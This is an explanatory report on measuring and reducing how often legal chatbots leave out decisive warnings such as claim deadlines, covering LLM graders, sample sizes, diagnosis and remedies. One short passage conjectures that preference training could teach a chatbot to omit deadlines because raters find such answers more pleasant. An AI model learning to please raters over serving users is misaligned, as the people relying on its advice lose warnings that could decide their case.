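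Newer judges do somewhat better. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared three of them with three attorneys on 341 rubric items. The judges' kappas for agreement with the attorneys' majority verdict ranged from 0.708 to 0.726, while the attorneys' kappa for agreement with each other was 0.644. Nagl cautions that agreement with a majority is not directly comparable to agreement among individuals.

Suppose three attorneys and a judge are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items, and their mistakes are independent. Two attorneys will agree 82% of the time. The majority of the three will be right 97.2% of the time, so the judge will agree with the majority about 88% of the time. Comparing these two agreement rates would make the judge seem six points better than the attorneys, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

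The Escher study addressed a different question, and the other figures cover all kinds of criteria, so none is specific to missing warnings. A judge could have an overall kappa of 0.6 and still grade deadline warnings poorly.

A judge's reliability can also depend on who wrote the answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, the judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human marker on solutions written by people but failed it on those written by models. Calibrating a judge on lawyers' letters might therefore not show how well it will mark chatbot answers.

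#### When the judge is badly wrong

The worst published failure of a language model as a grader comes from a Polish exam for people who want to decide public procurement disputes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write the judgment that candidates must draft. The official committee marked all three judgments, as did GPT-4o, which had the criteria and the correct legal analysis.

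| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee gave all three judgments 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28. Their scores for language and style were much closer. The committee also noted that the Bielik judgment did not address key points, such as the payment of the fee, and was dated before the appeal it decided.

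This test shows that a judge can fail even when it has the right answer, but it covered only three texts and used a judge that is now old, so it doesn't show how often judges fail. The criteria were also very broad. One offered up to 30 points for using laws that were real, necessary and applicable, which left the judge to work out what was missing. A specific criterion such as "Gives the deadline as 27 December 2026" leaves much less room for a fluent answer to sway the judge.

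Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, the judge marked 10.8% of answers wrong that people had accepted, sometimes because a correct answer wasn't specific enough. It made the opposite mistake on only 0.9%. A tester can't assume that a judge will tend to be too strict or too lenient.

#### Correcting the omission rate for the judge's errors

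The tester should have lawyers grade a sample without seeing the judge's grades, and then calculate two error rates instead of relying on kappa alone. The first is how often the judge credits a missing warning, and the second is how often it marks a warning as missing when the answer gave it.

Suppose a chatbot should have given 200 decisive warnings and left out 20. The judge credits 20% of the missing ones, so it detects 16. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other 180 as missing, which adds nine. The reported omission rate is 25 out of 200, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 10%. If the tester knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered:

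(0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.10

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates, and a small sample with few omissions gives a poor estimate of the first. The tester should therefore include many answers with known omissions, deleting warnings from complete answers if necessary. For decisive warnings, a lawyer should also read every answer that the judge marked as missing one. In this example, the lawyer would read at most 25 answers and remove the nine false alarms.

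### Why not ask lawyers which answer is better?

Instead of grading answers against a list, lawyers can more simply compare two answers and choose the better one. The best evidence for this approach comes from *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model write answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in its analysis, completeness and other respects. Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the answers, sometimes by scoring them against expert rubrics and sometimes by choosing between two.

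Lawyers' direct choices between answers matched the intended order much better than the rubric scores did. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The gap was smaller in individual comparisons. Lawyers picked the better answer 66.9% of the time when they chose directly, while the better answer had the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time. Choosing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

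Part of the advantage may come from length. The better answers were usually longer, and when the researchers reversed this pattern in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answers was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, since good legal answers may need to be longer, but it is a concern for an omission test because a long answer can still leave out the deadline.

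When the researchers compared answers of different quality on a single rubric criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. This is a weakness for ranking answers, but it matters much less for counting omissions. If every answer leaves out the Acas step, they all tie on that criterion, and the tester learns that they all left it out. A lawyer asked to choose between two of those answers would have to pick one, and that choice would not reveal the omission.

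Comparisons can still help check the list. If lawyers repeatedly prefer the answer with the lower score, they may be responding to length or style, or they may have noticed a warning that the list lacks. Asking them to explain their choice in a sentence would help distinguish these reasons.

### Repeated runs

A chatbot can give the deadline the first time someone asks a question and leave it out the next. Each user normally sees one answer, so the tester should run every question several times in fresh conversations and average the results. Escher et al. and Akyürek et al. both used three runs.

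Chatbots with the same average omission rate can fail in different ways. Suppose that ten questions each have one decisive warning and the tester runs each question ten times. A chatbot that always omits the warning on only three questions has an omission rate of 30%, and so does one that omits it in three runs out of ten on every question. The first chatbot's omissions are limited to particular topics, while the second could omit the warning on any of the questions. Reporting how many questions had at least one decisive omission would show this difference, because the count would be three for the first chatbot and ten for the second.

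Running the judge several times is less useful. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) separates a judge's errors into random variation, which averaging reduces, and systematic error, which averaging leaves unchanged. A judge that always accepts "time limits may apply" as a deadline will accept it in every run. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, although they could hardly detect omissions.

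### Conversations with several turns

Users often ask a follow-up question, so the tester has to decide whether a warning in a later reply counts. In Ryan and Hardie's test, the follow-up question lowered the omission rate from 100% to 75%. Both figures are useful because some users stop after the first answer.

Suppose the worker in Leeds first asks whether her dismissal was unfair and then asks for help with an appeal letter. A warning in the first reply should normally count for the whole conversation, since she has read it. The tester should also mark the second reply separately, against its own list, because she is now about to rely on an internal appeal, and the warning that an appeal doesn't pause the deadline for a legal claim has become decisive.

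The tester also needs a script for the user. It should include a sheet of facts, such as the date of dismissal and the length of service, that the user gives only if the chatbot asks. Otherwise a chatbot gains nothing by asking a good question. The scripted messages should never mention a time limit.

Some benchmarks use fixed conversations instead. About 30% of PRBench conversations have several turns, but another model wrote the earlier replies, and the rubric covers only the final reply. Every chatbot therefore has the same starting point, but the results cannot show whether it would have given the warning earlier or asked for the fact that made the warning necessary.

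### Warnings that don't apply

A chatbot could achieve an omission rate of zero by adding every employment deadline to every answer, including those for equal pay claims and Scottish contracts.

Some marking schemes deduct points for irrelevant material. Akyürek and colleagues allow negative criteria for it, with one to three points off for minor tangents. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar method, in which experts sort items into those an answer must have, should have and should avoid.

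When measuring omissions, it is better to count irrelevant warnings separately than to subtract points for them. Suppose each one lowered the score by two points. An answer that gave the worker all four warnings and five irrelevant ones would score 15 out of 25, the same as an answer that left out only her deadline. Yet leaving out the deadline could lose her the claim, while the irrelevant warnings would just make the answer tiresome to read.

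The lawyers should agree in advance which warnings are clearly irrelevant, such as the seven-day limit for interim relief in this worker's case. A lawyer should review any other unlisted warning that appears repeatedly. If it belongs on the list, the tester adds it and re-marks the answers already finished.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a chatbot answers 60 questions and never omits a decisive warning. This good result doesn't show that the true omission rate is zero. If the chatbot omitted a decisive warning on 5% of all such questions, the chance of seeing no omissions in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The result is therefore barely compatible with a true rate near 5%, which would leave one user in twenty without a warning that could decide their case.

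Dividing three by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of this limit. With 60 questions it is 5%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 questions with no decisive omissions. If the test does find omissions, the uncertainty is larger than many people expect. Six omissions in 60 answers is a rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 20%.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Running 20 questions three times each produces 60 answers, but the limit must be calculated from the 20 independent questions, which makes it about 14%. Using 60 versions of the same dismissal question with different names would be worse still. The questions should vary in type of dispute, place and applicable deadline, because a perfect result on 60 questions about dismissal under English law is no evidence about evictions in Florida. They should also resemble what users ask.

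Warnings in the same answer aren't independent, because a chatbot that ignores procedure may omit all of them. When calculating an interval for the omission rate, the tester should therefore resample whole questions, not individual warnings. Chen and colleagues did this for LexRubric and compared models on the same questions. Even with 649 questions, they could not tell which of the top two models was better, since the scores differed by 0.09 percentage points, with an interval from −1.06 to 1.25. A test with 60 questions will usually distinguish only chatbots whose results are far apart.

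## Why chatbots leave warnings out and what reduces it

An omission rate measures how often a chatbot leaves warnings out, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. A chatbot that has learned an old time limit needs an up-to-date source, while one that has learned the right limit but doesn't mention it needs an instruction to do so. Asking the question again in slightly different ways can often distinguish the two cases.

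### Finding the cause by asking again

Suppose someone sends a chatbot the Leeds worker's question on 7 December 2026 without the place or the date: "I had a permanent job at a warehouse for three years. They sacked me on the spot for being too slow. Nobody had ever warned me. Is that unfair dismissal?" The chatbot explains unfair dismissal well and doesn't mention a time limit. The tester then tries four more versions, each keeping what the previous one added:

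1. Ask for the deadline: "How long do I have to bring a claim?"
2. Add the place: "The warehouse was in Leeds."
3. Add the date: "They dismissed me on 28 September 2026."
4. Paste in the statute, including the rule on which dismissals get the new six-month limit.

The tester should run each version several times, each time in a new conversation, because a chatbot that has already seen a question about deadlines may keep mentioning them. The tester should also switch off web search at first, because otherwise a chatbot that looked the answer up will seem to have known it.

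| First version to get the right deadline | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The chatbot had the rule but did not volunteer it | An instruction to check time limits |
| Place added | It assumed another country or stayed general | Asking where the user is |
| Date added | It knew both limits but not which one applied | Asking for the date |
| Statute added | It did not have the current rule | Retrieval from an official source |
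| None | It misread the rule or miscounted | A deadline calculator |

The right answer in the first row would have to be conditional, such as "in England, three months minus a day if you lost your job before October". If the chatbot's only reply is a question about where she worked, the tester needs the second version to find out whether the chatbot can state the rule.

All four versions ask for the deadline, so they can't show whether the missing place or date caused the original silence. For that, the tester should add both facts to the original question and still not mention a deadline. Suppose 20 runs of each produce these results:

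| Question | Runs giving the right deadline |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 |
| Original, with place and date | 5 |
| Direct question, with place and date | 19 |

Giving the chatbot the place and date produced three more correct warnings, and asking for the deadline produced another fourteen. This chatbot leaves warnings out mainly because it answers only the question asked. It can nearly always state the rule, so pasting in the statute would help very little.

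### Knowing a rule and not using it

The closest published version of this diagnosis is about the choice between old and new law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases and asked which legal provisions applied. China combined many of its civil statutes into a single Civil Code in 2021, but the old statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. In the main comparison, every model scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did.

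The researchers then tested the models' knowledge. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time when asked whether a provision came from the Code or from an earlier statute. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about when each law applies. These tests are easier than recalling a rule unprompted, since guessing would score about 50% on questions with two options. Even so, the gap is too wide for ignorance to be the main explanation.

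It is therefore well established that a model can have learned a legal rule and still fail to apply it. The same failure may explain missing deadlines in tenancy and employment answers, but this is an inference, because these models chose the wrong law rather than leaving out a warning. Ryan and Hardie's 2023 test is consistent with it, since ChatGPT 4 gave the time limit and the Acas step only after a follow-up question. But the follow-up also mentioned English law, which may be why the answer changed.

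### Assuming a place

When a question names no country, a chatbot can assume one, compare several or give only general principles. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts of this kind in English and Chinese, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". With no added instructions, the four American models used US rules in 29% of their English answers, compared several countries in 35% and stayed general in 35%.

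Telling the American models to answer "directly and concisely" barely changed how often they used US rules, which rose to 30%. Telling them to give only one answer had a much larger effect. Across all seven models, 74.5% of answers in English then used US rules, and 53.3% of answers in Chinese used China's rules.

Chatbots do make this assumption, and a developer can make it worse by requiring a single answer. General answers may matter just as much for omissions, because an answer that names no country can hardly give a specific deadline. Wang and Suresh did not record deadlines, and their prompts only named topics rather than giving people's accounts of their problems.

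*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer information-seeking questions, has a criterion that testers can use to count these assumptions. If the user gives no sign of being in the United States, an answer fails when it treats an American concept such as at-will employment as universal. It passes if it prominently acknowledges that the information is American or prompts the user to check local rules.

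#### When the chatbot knows the place

Telling a chatbot where a problem happened does not guarantee that it will get the local law right. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit, removed anything that identified a location, and put each one to three models as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer, cite a law and summarise it. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the actual text of the laws.

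| City | Answers with any error in the law | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Housing was the worst subject, with errors in 65% of answers across the three cities, compared with 44% for employment. All 32 answers that cited the New South Wales tenancy act got it wrong, while 39% of those citing Australia's national employment law got that law wrong. Curran and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contains less text about the law of smaller places, but they had no access to the data to check.

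These figures measure invented or misstated law, not omissions. A summary that correctly described one section of a tenancy act would count as accurate even if it left out the tenant's deadline in the next section. The models also date from late 2024. The study does suggest that putting "Sydney" in the question may lead a chatbot to misstate a rule it would otherwise have left out.

The researchers also ran every question ten times and found that the more often a model repeated the same answer, the less likely that answer was to be wrong. A user can therefore check an answer by asking the direct question more than once. If the chatbot gives three months in one run and six in the next, it is probably not a reliable source for the limit. Agreement is less reassuring after a change in the law, because a chatbot trained on the old limit may repeat it every time.

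### Outdated law

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 115 questions about German statutes that had changed after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice in February 2025, and the landlord says the objection needs a handwritten signature. The law required one until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then.

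Without outside help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of these questions and gave fully correct reasoning on none. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so 40% is no better than guessing. The model's instructions were to flag when it had too little information, but it never did.

Outdated training is therefore a proven cause of wrong warnings. It is less clearly a cause of missing ones, since a model that learned an old deadline can still state it. But if a legislature adds a new notice requirement after a model's training ends, the model can't warn anyone about it without looking it up.

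New law can also cause errors. The models that Huang and colleagues tested mostly erred by applying the new Code to older events. A chatbot that did the same with England's six-month limit would tell the Leeds worker that she has until 27 March 2027, three months after her real deadline. Newer models do better but still make this mistake. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.33 and 0.41 on the old-law cases and Claude Opus 5.5 between 0.28 and 0.32, while both scored around 0.7 on the new-law cases.

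### Training that rewards satisfying answers

Developers train chatbots partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. Someone who doesn't know there is a time limit for challenging a dismissal has no reason to prefer the answer that mentions it, and may find the other more pleasant to read. Over many such comparisons, a chatbot could learn to leave deadlines out.

This explanation is conjecture. It fits Fox and colleagues' finding that judge models are poor at noticing what an answer lacks, since developers also use models as judges in training. But the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* tended to prefer longer answers, and a preference for length would instead encourage a chatbot to add warnings.

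Re-asking can't settle the matter because it leaves the model's training unchanged. Some developers of open-weight models publish versions from before and after this stage of training. Running the same questions on both versions would be a fairer test, as long as the earlier one is conversational enough to answer them.

### An instruction to check time limits first

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the chatbot's standing instructions, such as "For any question about a dismissal or an eviction, check whether a deadline applies and state it first." The closest evidence again comes from Huang and colleagues, who reminded models to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied to them retroactively, without saying which law to choose.

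| Model and setting | Score without reminder | Score with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.082 | 0.444 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.292 | 0.264 |

A reminder can help a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. Without the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.03 no matter how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

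The experiment is also limited because the researchers tested the reminder only on cases where the old law applied. A reminder that simply pushed models towards old law would have raised those scores too, and the experiment would not have shown any harm to new-law cases.

An instruction to warn about deadlines carries a similar risk, because the chatbot may give a deadline where none applies or guess one it doesn't know. The tester should include some questions with no urgent deadline, run every question with and without the instruction, and compare wrong and irrelevant warnings as well as omissions.

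### Asking for the place and the date

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers. Two studies show how well models ask such questions during legal intake, when an organisation decides whether and how it can help someone.

The earlier study, *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. Steenhuis and Westermann built a tool that used GPT-4-turbo to tell tenants in Missouri whether they were likely to qualify for free legal help. A legal aid attorney read 11 simulated conversations and found that in 63% of them the tool had missed follow-up questions that would have improved the intake. The attorney still gave the tool full marks for overall satisfaction, so an expert's satisfaction doesn't prove that a chatbot asked everything it should have. In a separate test of eight models' first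 replies, the most common error was asking an unnecessary question.

The newer study, *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* by Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), tested a system that the Oregon State Bar uses to match people with the right kind of lawyer. Each of the study's 200 invented scenarios had a hidden fact that could change the match. For example, someone with a knee injury had been hurt while stocking shelves at work, which makes it a workers' compensation case.

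| Type of scenario | Hidden fact drawn out |
|---|---|
| All | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| Tenant or landlord | 19 of 20 |
| Employee or employer | 18 of 20 |
| Employment hearing before a state agency | 4 of 20 |
| Domestic violence | 2 of 20 |

In the 138 scenarios where the system asked a useful question, it used the reply to correct 18 wrong matches but changed four right ones to wrong ones. In all four agency cases where it learned of a scheduled hearing, it still chose the wrong category. The study measured referrals, not deadlines, but a chatbot that ignores a hearing date could also fail to warn the user about it.

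Rewording the system's instructions did not improve its questions enough for the reviewing attorney, who usually disliked both versions she compared. Staff were much happier after the researchers added a stronger model, GPT-5, at a projected cost of $300 a year. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest dedicated screening questions for subjects that people may not raise themselves.

The same approach suits deadlines. A developer can make "When did the job end?" a standard question for every dismissal, instead of leaving it to the model to generate. The main drawback is that questions try the user's patience, and someone who gives up before replying gets no warning, so it is safer to give a conditional warning first and then ask.

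### Looking up the law

General web search is an unreliable remedy. Akyürek and colleagues ran the 250 hardest legal tasks in PRBench with and without it:

| Model | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.325 | 0.374 |
| o3 | 0.352 | 0.398 |
| GPT-5 | 0.377 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.294 | 0.281 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.297 | 0.255 |

The researchers ran each model only once, so the small changes for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be chance. Where search made results worse, they attribute this to models relying on the search results instead of writing a coherent answer. The tasks were also meant to be solvable by reasoning alone, so search could help less than it would on a question about a recent change in the law.

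The 2026 results from Prior and colleagues cover exactly that kind of question. They compared web search with a system that took the date from the question and gave the model only statutes in force on that date. (The range for Claude reflects two ways of selecting the provisions.)

| Right outcome on recently changed law | No help | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
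| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

Removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy. Even with the right statutes, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning.

Such a system needs a collection of past and present statutes. Germany has no official machine-readable one, so the researchers used a private website. Having a model update the statutes would be risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models merged a single amendment into a statute exactly right only 50% of the time, and a chain of amendments 21% of the time. It also cites work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers.

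The gains can be smaller elsewhere. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, giving models the text in force at the time instead of the current text raised their scores by 0.25 points out of 10 for amended laws and 0.79 for repealed ones. When the system had to find the old text by searching, the gains fell to 0.11 and 0.47.

A date filter also needs the right date. If it used the day an English worker was told of her dismissal instead of the day her notice ended, it could retrieve the wrong time limit.

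A search can also miss the provision that a warning should be based on, a problem none of these tests addresses. A search for "is this unfair dismissal?" will tend to find the law on fairness, but the time limit is in a different section. A developer would have to make the system fetch the time-limit provision for every dismissal question, whether or not the user asked about time.

### Calculating the date in code

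A model can apply the right rule and still give the wrong verdict. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) asked models whether claims were in time when conciliation could pause the time limit. In six of the 21 responses from three GPT models, the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. All six called a late claim timely, which is more dangerous than the opposite mistake because a user who believes it sees no need to hurry.

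Their alternative is to have a model pick out the dated events in a document and let ordinary code do the counting. This largely removes the arithmetic errors, but the system can still start from the wrong event, which caused nearly all the errors when they tried it on contracts. For example, if the code receives the date on a German dismissal letter instead of the date the letter arrived, it will calculate the wrong deadline.

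The main drawback is that someone has to write the rules for each place and type of claim, and revise them whenever the law changes. An error in the code will also affect every user to whom the faulty rule applies, and these rules are easy to get wrong. Heydari and Leowald, for example, summarised the German date rule incorrectly.

A deadline calculator reduces omissions only if the chatbot runs it on every dismissal or eviction question, not just when the user asks for a date. The chatbot also has to ask the user for any missing date the calculation needs.

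### Lawyers' criteria as a training reward

Developers can also change the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The scoring system is often a reward model, which is a model trained to judge answers. If the score depended partly on a lawyer's list of warnings the answer should include, leaving out a deadline would lower it. *LexReward* (2026) describes a system that turns a set of legal quality standards into criteria for this kind of scoring.

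People probably have to write the scoring criteria. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that criteria written by models did not consistently help reward models judge legal answers. The paper says this is probably because the models' criteria stressed general qualities such as clarity and completeness, while lawyers' criteria were specific to the task. A scorer that checks only whether an answer is "complete" may easily pass one that leaves out a deadline.

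Criteria written by lawyers are expensive. For LexRubric, Chen and colleagues paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question for a reference answer and its criteria, and three experts worked on each question. That comes to roughly $130 to $220 per question, or $86,000 to $143,000 for all 649. Some criteria would also need replacing whenever the law changed.

Heydari and Leowald propose a cheaper source of reward, in which a program checks whether a model has translated a legal rule into working code. They have not yet tested it against existing systems. The reward would also do more to make a model accurate about legal rules than to make it tell users about them, because a model could earn full marks for coding a deadline and never mention it to a dismissed worker.

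A reward for warnings also needs a penalty for irrelevant ones, or the model may learn to list every deadline it knows.

### Whether more warnings bury the important one

Several of these remedies could add so many warnings to answers that readers miss the one that matters. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that long answers covering several countries are harder to read and that frequent questions are a burden, but they did not test either effect on users.

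The Oregon study offers a little evidence about wording. When the researchers required the system to explain legal terms in brackets, along with other changes, its pass rate, as scored by a judge model, rose from 84% to 90%. But the reviewing attorney preferred the earlier wording in 79 sets of questions and the later wording in 64, a difference that could be due to chance. An attorney's preference is also a poor guide to what a worried tenant will notice. Neither study measured whether lay readers remember a deadline or act on it.

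The objection is a good reason to limit the number of warnings and think about their order. It is a weak reason to leave out a decisive one, which usually takes only a sentence. The Leeds worker, who asks on 7 December about her dismissal on 28 September, could receive this answer:

> You must notify Acas before you can claim, and the last day to do that is 27 December 2026. Appealing to your employer does not extend that date. This may well be unfair dismissal, because you had worked there for three years and they sacked you for slow work without any warning. It would help to keep your contract, payslips and any messages about your performance. If a health problem slowed you down, you may also have a discrimination claim.

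The first two sentences contain all three vital warnings on her reference list. The answer scores 23 out of 25, omitting only the optional note about Northern Ireland. She could stop reading after two lines and still know what to do, although giving the deadline before answering her question may seem abrupt. The warning also belongs in the first reply because chatbots are less likely to refer users to a lawyer in later replies.

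Answers are harder to keep short when the user leaves out facts. If an American tenant has received court papers but doesn't say which state they are in, a good answer would begin, "You may have as little as five working days to respond, and you could lose your home if you miss the deadline. Which state are you in, and when did you get the papers?"

A tester can measure the trade-off with members of the public. One group reads the answer with the deadline first, another reads the same sentences with the deadline last, and a third reads a version with ten extra warnings. Everyone then puts the answer away and writes down what the worker must do and by when.
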